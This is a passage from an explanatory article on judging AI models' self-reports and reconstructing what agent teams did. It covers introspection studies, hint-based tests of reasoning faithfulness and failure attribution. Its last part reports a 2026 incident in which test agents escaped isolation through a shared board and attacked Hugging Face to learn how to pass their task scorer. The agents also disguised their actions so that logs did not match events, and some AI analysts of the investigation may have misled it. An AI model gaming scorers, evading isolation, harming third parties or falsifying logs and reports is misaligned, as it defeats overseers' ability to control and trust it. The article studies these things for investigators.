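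- Gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a change at all. Zou and colleagues selected 32 in each model, which is 3% to 4% of its heads. If they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none". The reverse replacement produced reports of changes that hadn't happened.
- Router heads, of which each model has only one or two, sit in a later layer and help select the position. When the researchers made them attend to a different token, the model most often reported that token instead, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

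If the gate heads behaved as if nothing had happened, the model tended to answer "none" even when the router heads had the right position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise finds that detecting a change and identifying it depend on largely separate mechanisms. TJ had a similar problem, since her left hemisphere denied feeling what her left hand could locate. A denial may come from the part that controls the report while another part has the information.

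### Looking for grounding inside the model

Injected thoughts are artificial, so a model might detect them and still have no insight into its ordinary workings. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) therefore trains models to report simple internal signals that arise without injection. It finds moderate overlap between the attention heads used to report injected changes and those used to report natural signals. Its experiments don't show whether models have privileged access before such training.

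In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied how a model reports preferences it has learned. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices on behalf of 100 invented characters. One character, for example, might be buying a washing machine and care about noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers randomly picked how much weight each character gave each attribute, so the model couldn't infer the weights from common sense, and they never mentioned the weights in training. Then they asked the model to state the weights and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

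| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between its stated weights and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. Smaller models from the same family also learned to choose well but never described their choices accurately, and at two sizes the weights they stated tended to be the reverse of the ones they used. So the fact that a model does a task well is not evidence that it can explain how it does it.

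Atkinson and colleagues also measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 matched models that chose equally well but reported badly. This suggests that an accurate report draws on the same representations as the choice. If the method works outside this narrow setting, an investigator could use it to judge reports that can't be checked against behaviour. So far it has separated only models that the researchers had selected as clearly good or clearly bad reporters.

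Geiping trains models to answer questions about their internal states that have definite answers, such as which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time. He reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. He compares this skill to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because an outsider with access to the model can check every answer. A model that has learned to name its experts correctly may still be wrong about its reasons.

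### How asking changes the answer

Some developers ask models to rate their own states on a numerical scale. In its welfare assessments, for example, Anthropic has asked Claude models to rate their sentiment. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested whether such ratings measure the state a model was in before the question. Each of eight models, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user.

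For each model, the researchers built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. A probe is a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, text written as a happy character from text written as a sad one. The researchers read each probe over the model's latest reply, then asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9 and read the probe again as it began to answer. To isolate the effect of the question, they also read the probe as the model began to reply to the user's real next message.

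The rating question typically shifted the probe's reading by 3.1 standard deviations compared with the real message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings. The ratings tracked the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. In the cases with a clear positive relation, the probe's reading after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.0% for the reading before it.

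Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that part of the later relation may arise because the model is already preparing to write a number at that point. But the ratings aren't arbitrary, since pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. So the reports are partly grounded in the model's internal state, but the question has altered that state.

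The ratings also don't distinguish well between states. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to each of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when picking at random would give 8. A more sensitive comparison found that ratings were slightly more closely related to their own probes than to the others. A model's ratings of the user's state were related to its ratings of itself almost as strongly as its ratings of "the assistant" were. Larger models' ratings distinguished the model from the user somewhat better, but didn't track the state before the question any better.

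Unlike a human interviewer, who can't avoid disturbing the person who answers, an investigator can question a copy of the model and leave the original conversation untouched, as Martorell and Bianchi did. The question still disturbs the copy, and the rating comes from that copy. If the earlier state is what matters, the investigator has to measure it before asking the question, or show that ratings track it.

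### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

Another test of privileged access is to have a model predict its own behaviour. Lindsey recounts that Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what the models themselves would do in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the same behaviour, which seems to show that the first had information about itself that the second couldn't learn from examples.

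Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald offered the simpler explanation that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Anna's twin sister has no access to Anna's mind, but she might predict Anna's choice of pizza better than a stranger would by imagining what she would choose herself. Every model is most similar to itself, so it should be its own best predictor. In their tests of models' knowledge of language, they found that models predicted themselves no better than similarity would explain.

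The two studies used different tasks, and only the first trained its models to predict themselves, so both results may be right. To separate the explanations, an investigator needs to test several other models that vary in how similar they are to the target. Suppose three models whose answers agree with the target's 60%, 70% and 80% of the time predict its answers correctly 55%, 60% and 65% of the time. If the trend continues, a model that always agrees with the target would predict it correctly 75% of the time. If the target predicts itself correctly 75% of the time, similarity is enough to explain it. If it does so 85% of the time, it seems to have some further source of information.

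A model can have a real advantage in predicting its own answers without inspecting an internal state. Singh and colleagues point out that it could predict its answer to a question by running the same computation it would use to answer it. Lindsey also thinks that models draw on privileged access to their own learned abstractions here, but that these experiments don't show explicit awareness of how they process information. This distinction hardly matters for forecasting, but it does matter when the model explains why it would choose something, because working out an answer in advance doesn't reveal its causes.

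### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon considered the safest kind of verbal report. But the written reasoning also becomes input to the model, so it can influence the answer as well as record how the model reached it. Anyone who sees the text can use it too, so its value as evidence depends on whether it includes what influenced the answer, not on privileged access.

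Researchers test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a false claim that an expert chose answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning and the final answer mention the hint. Earlier work had shown that reasoning models fail to acknowledge some hints that influence them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked the reasoning and the answer separately for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open-weight model.

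| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning didn't mention the hint in about 12% of cases, and the answer didn't mention it in about 67%. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the influences that the reasoning mentioned. The researchers looked for keywords that refer to the hint, but reasoning can mention an expert's opinion without disclosing that the opinion influenced the answer. The 88% of cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint is therefore an upper limit on how often it discloses the influence.

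*Lie to Me* (2026) finds large differences between families of models, but in every family, models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The paper describes the gap between what models acknowledge in their reasoning and in their answers as systematic suppression. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, embarrassing or not. An investigator could test this by comparing how often answers omit misleading hints with how often they omit legitimate evidence that was equally influential. If models omit both equally often, brevity is enough to explain the gap.

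Hints also test only for influences that the researchers planted. To find out whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all, researchers can change a step in it and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the text didn't produce the answer, even if every sentence in it is true.

### A checklist for accepting or discounting a report

Suppose a language model screens loan applications and reports that it rejected one because the applicant's income was too low. The investigator can check this report in the following ways, most of which require only running the model again.

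| Check | In the loan case | When to discount the report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision depend on the stated cause? | Raise the income, change nothing else, and rerun the application several times | The decision stays the same and no other reason would have been enough on its own |
| Does the report follow the cause? | Find applications that the model rejects because of the address, and ask why | It still blames income |
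| Could the model have read the answer off its own output? | Ask in a copy of the conversation without its earlier comments | The explanation changes or disappears |
| Could an outsider do as well? | Give the application and the decision to several other models, including similar ones, and ask for the likely reason | They are right as often, so the report adds nothing to their guess |
| How often does the model agree to false causes? | Ask whether a detail that isn't on the form influenced it | It often says yes |
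| How often does it admit to real ones? | Plant an influence, such as a note from a manager, and ask about it | It rarely admits the influence, so its denials are worth little |
| Does the wording matter? | Ask in several ways and change the order of the options | The answer follows the wording |
| Did the question create the state? | For a claim such as "I was unsure", compare it with activations or reasoning from before the question | It matches only what came after |
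| Which parts has anyone checked? | Separate the claim about income from any story about weighing the case carefully | Accept the checked part and leave out the story |

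## Reconstructing what a team of AI agents did

Suppose a team of agents screens loan applications. Each applicant gets one letter with one reason, but the agent that wrote the letter may never have seen the application. Before checking whether the stated reason is true, an investigator has to find out which agent made the decision and what information it had.

### Behind the single interface

Teams often look like single agents because engineers design them to. Boer and Sileno give IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as one example. Many question-answering components competed inside it, and the system gave the answer with the highest score. The answer alone didn't show which component had found it.

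A team's architecture also determines which agent can see which information. To look behind the interface, an investigator therefore needs separate records for each agent:

- Messages, with their senders and recipients.
- Tool calls and their results, which show whether an agent that claims to have checked a file ever opened it.
- Timestamps precise enough to put the steps in order. If two agents give the same wrong figure, the later one may have copied it, but the earlier one can't have.
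- The full input each agent had at each step. An agent can't have ignored a warning that the software never passed on to it.

In an invented example, a team of agents orders lunch for a conference. A reader agent opens the registration list, which has 180 names, but reports 80. A buyer agent orders 80 meals from the more expensive of two suppliers. A checker agent is supposed to compare the order with the list, but approves it without opening the list. A lead agent then tells the organisers that there will be lunch for everyone.

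The log shows which agent took each step, and the wrong number came from the reader. It doesn't show which step changed the outcome, since either a correct number or a proper check might have saved the lunch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns more generally that even a complete record may support several causal explanations.

The investigator also can't tell from the log what goal, if any, the team as a whole was pursuing. The team may have been trying to feed everyone, or each agent may only have been completing its own form. To find out, the investigator can change the circumstances, for example by making both suppliers unavailable. A team that is trying to feed everyone should then look for a third supplier.

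### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified what goes wrong in such teams. Six experts studied 150 traces, or complete records of runs, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- System design: for example, agents disobey the task, repeat steps, lose track of earlier conversation or don't recognise that they have finished.
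- Misalignment between agents: for example, agents withhold information, ignore what others tell them or don't ask when something is unclear.
- Task verification: for example, agents stop too early or approve a wrong result.

In the first category, the most common failures were repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task was complete (12.4%) and not following the task instructions (11.8%). In an example from the second category, a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed. The supervisor didn't ask, and its logins kept failing. Someone who saw only the supervisor's actions might have blamed the supervisor alone.

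The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Three experts labelled 15 traces in three rounds, revising the definitions after each round, and reached a kappa of 0.88. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, but its kappa was only 0.77. These two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, presumably because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked about 17% of the failures it reported.

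Agreement about a label doesn't show that the labelled failure changed the outcome. A team may repeat a step five times and then fail for another reason. Changing the system to prevent the failure, then measuring the outcome, provides better evidence. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, they recorded a 9.4% increase in task success.

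The categories also depend on what the agents share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in teams whose agents hold private information. Some of the original failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't happen in these teams. The paper also includes failures that the original list lacks, such as "undiscovered capability". Both kinds of team can delegate work and then fail to use the result.

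### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the source of a failure. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams. An algorithm built most of the teams, and engineers designed one, Magentic-One, by hand.

They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have made a failed run succeed. If a run has several, they count the earliest. In the lunch example, under this rule the fault lies with the reader and not the checker, even though the checker's only job was to catch such errors. The rule is a convention for getting one answer per run, and an organisation might reasonably prefer another.

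Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or nearly half an hour on each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and sometimes disagreed about these, so they discussed them until they agreed. They worked from the logs and did not rerun the tasks with the mistakes corrected, so the "correct" answers are expert judgements about what would have happened.

The researchers gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. The table averages the results over both types of team, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

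| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half containing the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Read one step at a time until an error appears | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two best figures, 53.5% and 14.2%, come from different methods, and 14.2% is less than three percentage points better than guessing. Even the 53.5% may overstate the model's ability. In Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other, so always blaming that agent would have been more accurate than guessing at random, without reading the log.

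Knowing the right answer to the task often helped. In the automatically built teams, reading one step at a time found the right step in 25.5% of runs with the answer and 15.3% without it, compared with 19.1% expected from guessing. Investigators of real incidents often don't have such an answer. Accuracy in finding the step also fell as logs got longer, to almost zero in logs of 93 to 130 steps.

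The methods were more useful across many runs. All three correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that was most often at fault. This may be enough for an engineer deciding which agent to improve, but it isn't enough for an investigator reconstructing a particular incident.

### Results from 2026

Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but some researchers doubt that each failure has a single correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that experts disagree about which step caused a failure, and that GPT-5.1's answers vary in a similar way across repeated attempts. Its benchmark therefore compares a ranking of suspect steps with the views of several experts. Language models do well on this benchmark if researchers sample many answers.

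This supports using a model to draw up a shortlist of steps. It doesn't show that the first step on the list caused the failure, because experts and models may both pick the same conspicuous but harmless mistake.

Other researchers have tried to obtain better labels. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained on runs that its developers had either replayed with changes or deliberately given a fault. When the developers plant a fault, they know where it is. Planted faults may still be easier to find than natural ones, so a tracer also needs testing on natural failures.

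In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models were given the same information, only a team's final answer and the correct one, and disagreed about why the team had failed. This is weak evidence of how well they could judge a full log, but it shows that diagnosing a team from its output is risky, especially since faulty runs often finish without an error message.

In August 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* still cited the accuracies from Who&When, 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step, as evidence that finding causes is much harder than keeping logs. A model's diagnosis of a single run is therefore best treated as a guess to test.

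### Replaying a run

An investigator can test such a guess by restarting the team from a saved copy, changing one step and letting the later steps run again. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, the investigator also needs replays in which the suspect step is unchanged.

These are invented results for the lunch team, where success means ordering 180 meals.

| Step | Successes with the original step | Successes with the step corrected |
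|---|---|---|
| Reader reports 80 guests | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Buyer chooses the dearer supplier | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Checker approves without opening the list | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Without any correction, 20% of the replays succeed, because the checker happens to open the list and catches the error. Correcting the reader's number raises the success rate to 90%, and correcting the checker works almost as well. The buyer's choice wasted money but made no clear difference to the number of meals. The replays therefore show two steps where a correction could have saved the lunch, but they can't show which agent deserves the blame.

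Replaying each step only once would be misleading, because correcting the supplier would seem to rescue the lunch about a quarter of the time, even though the supplier hardly matters. The problem gets worse in longer runs. Suppose nine harmless steps come before the real error, and any replay has a 20% chance of succeeding even if the correction makes no difference. The chance that correcting at least one harmless step seems to work is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. An investigator who blamed the earliest step whose correction seemed to work would usually blame the wrong one.

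Replay also misleads if the correction includes information the agent never had. Rewriting the lead agent's last message as an order for 180 meals would make every run succeed, but the lead had no reason to doubt the number 80. The investigator should replace a step only with an action the agent could have taken given the information it had at the time. Judging this requires a record of each agent's input, which matters as much as the record of its actions.

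Some failures need two corrections. If the reader had reported the wrong number and the buyer had entered the wrong date, fixing either mistake alone would still leave most guests without lunch, so the run would have no decisive error as Zhang and colleagues define it. The investigator would have to correct both steps together, and could use the Shapley value to divide responsibility between them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points to a harder case, in which every component works as designed but their interaction causes an accident.

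Finally, the world may have changed since the original run. For example, the supplier may have sold out. A careless replay could also place a second real order. Using stored tool results avoids both problems until the corrected team makes a tool call that the original team didn't. If the original team never asked the price of 180 meals, there is no stored reply to return.

### When the lead agent reports for the team

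The lead agent's report that everyone would have lunch was wrong, but it agreed with everything the lead had read. The error was already in the messages from the reader and the checker. Even a perfect test of whether the lead was reporting its own internal state accurately would have missed the error.

To check such a report, the investigator can trace each claim back to a message and then to the tool result behind it. Suppose the lead writes that the checker compared the order with the registration list. The organisers could not tell from the report alone whether the lead passed on a false statement from a checker that never opened the list, or added the comparison itself after the checker said only "approved".

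Missing information may be a greater danger than misunderstood information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,430 traces in which agents made errors using tools or evidence. Agents ignored or didn't share a relevant result in 300 of them, and misread one in only 14. Another 567 contained weak, invented or unsupported evidence, which a lead agent could repeat without knowing it was unreliable.

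A summary can also hide how a team reached agreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team whose agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another team, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. A lead agent that saw only the final forecasts would have seen no disagreement to report.

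*POIROT* (2026) proposes that a team's own agents audit its failures. Outside models can judge many open-ended tasks about as consistently as people do, but they may need expert knowledge of the team's field. The team's agents may have that knowledge, but they may also repeat the mistake they are auditing. An investigator can at least question a separate copy of each agent, restored to a point before the agent read the lead's summary.

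No published study seems to have compared lead agents' summaries with full logs across many runs, so nobody knows how often these summaries are wrong, or whether the errors usually start with the lead agent or with its subagents.

### METR's investigation of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared message board. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

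METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what a team of AI agents did. METR evaluates advanced AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

METR had two main sources, a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and used each to help check the other. The agents chose their own names on the board, so at first METR couldn't be sure that each name always belonged to the same agent. METR became much more confident of this after finding the actions that had produced the messages, although one agent did impersonate another by accident.

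METR also randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did there.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates may still put events a few minutes apart in the wrong order, which matters when tracing which agent gave an idea to another.

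One such question was whether agents copied the idea of personal mailboxes on the board or invented it independently. An agent created the first mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one and described it in its reasoning as a new convention, so METR believes it had the idea independently. A later agent looked at an existing mailbox, then made its own and referred to the convention in its reasoning. Statistical measures of coordination, such as Riedl's, can't separate copying from independent invention this way, because they don't show what each agent had read.

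In at least 96 transcripts, agents disguised their actions so that the log didn't match what had happened. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better disguises. An investigator therefore can't assume that a log is accurate just because software produced it.

### How METR inferred motive

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

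Part of the evidence comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI analysts read the transcripts and labelled every motive they found.

| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
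| Follow an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Agents got 3.7 labels on average, so the table doesn't show which motive mattered most. When the analysts chose one main motive per agent, they picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR notes that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't check the labels in detail. The analysis also covered only agents that joined. If the agents that didn't join were just as interested in the scorer, that interest wouldn't explain why the others took part.

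The agents' mistaken beliefs are stronger evidence. They had already worked out how to produce answers that would earn full marks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way, so they put great effort into defeating a check that didn't exist. Someone who knew only the real scoring rules could not have predicted that effort, but it makes sense if we ascribe to the agents the goal of passing and this false belief.

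It is less clear whether the whole group was one agent. The records support a common aim among many agents better than they support a single decision maker. Some members risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which suggests a shared goal. One prominent coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, so it was influential but far from in sole control. Agents also overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and sometimes refused to take part.

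METR couldn't test this by replay because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents. No outside researcher could tell a new group of agents that the scorer didn't read transcripts and see whether they still attacked. The original events provide only ambiguous evidence. For example, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no link between Hugging Face and its task, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

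### What METR left uncertain

The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, often with one agent managing many others. METR's experience is the closest thing to a test of lead agents' summaries against logs, though METR didn't count the errors systematically. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's dishonest label for harmful code without making clear that the label was deceptive.

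The analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it can't rule out that the analysts deliberately misled it. The analysts' figures also changed with the instructions they were given. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches gave about 50%.

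METR doesn't know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or what they would have done next. It also didn't examine how training produced their behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR treats this as a separate inquiry, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI chose the period under study and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from allowing such investigations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for investigators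 with the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents.

Access affected the evidence as well as the wording. For METR's first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could make the attack look like the agents' main activity from the start. METR had to wait until its third visit to receive 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agents had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.
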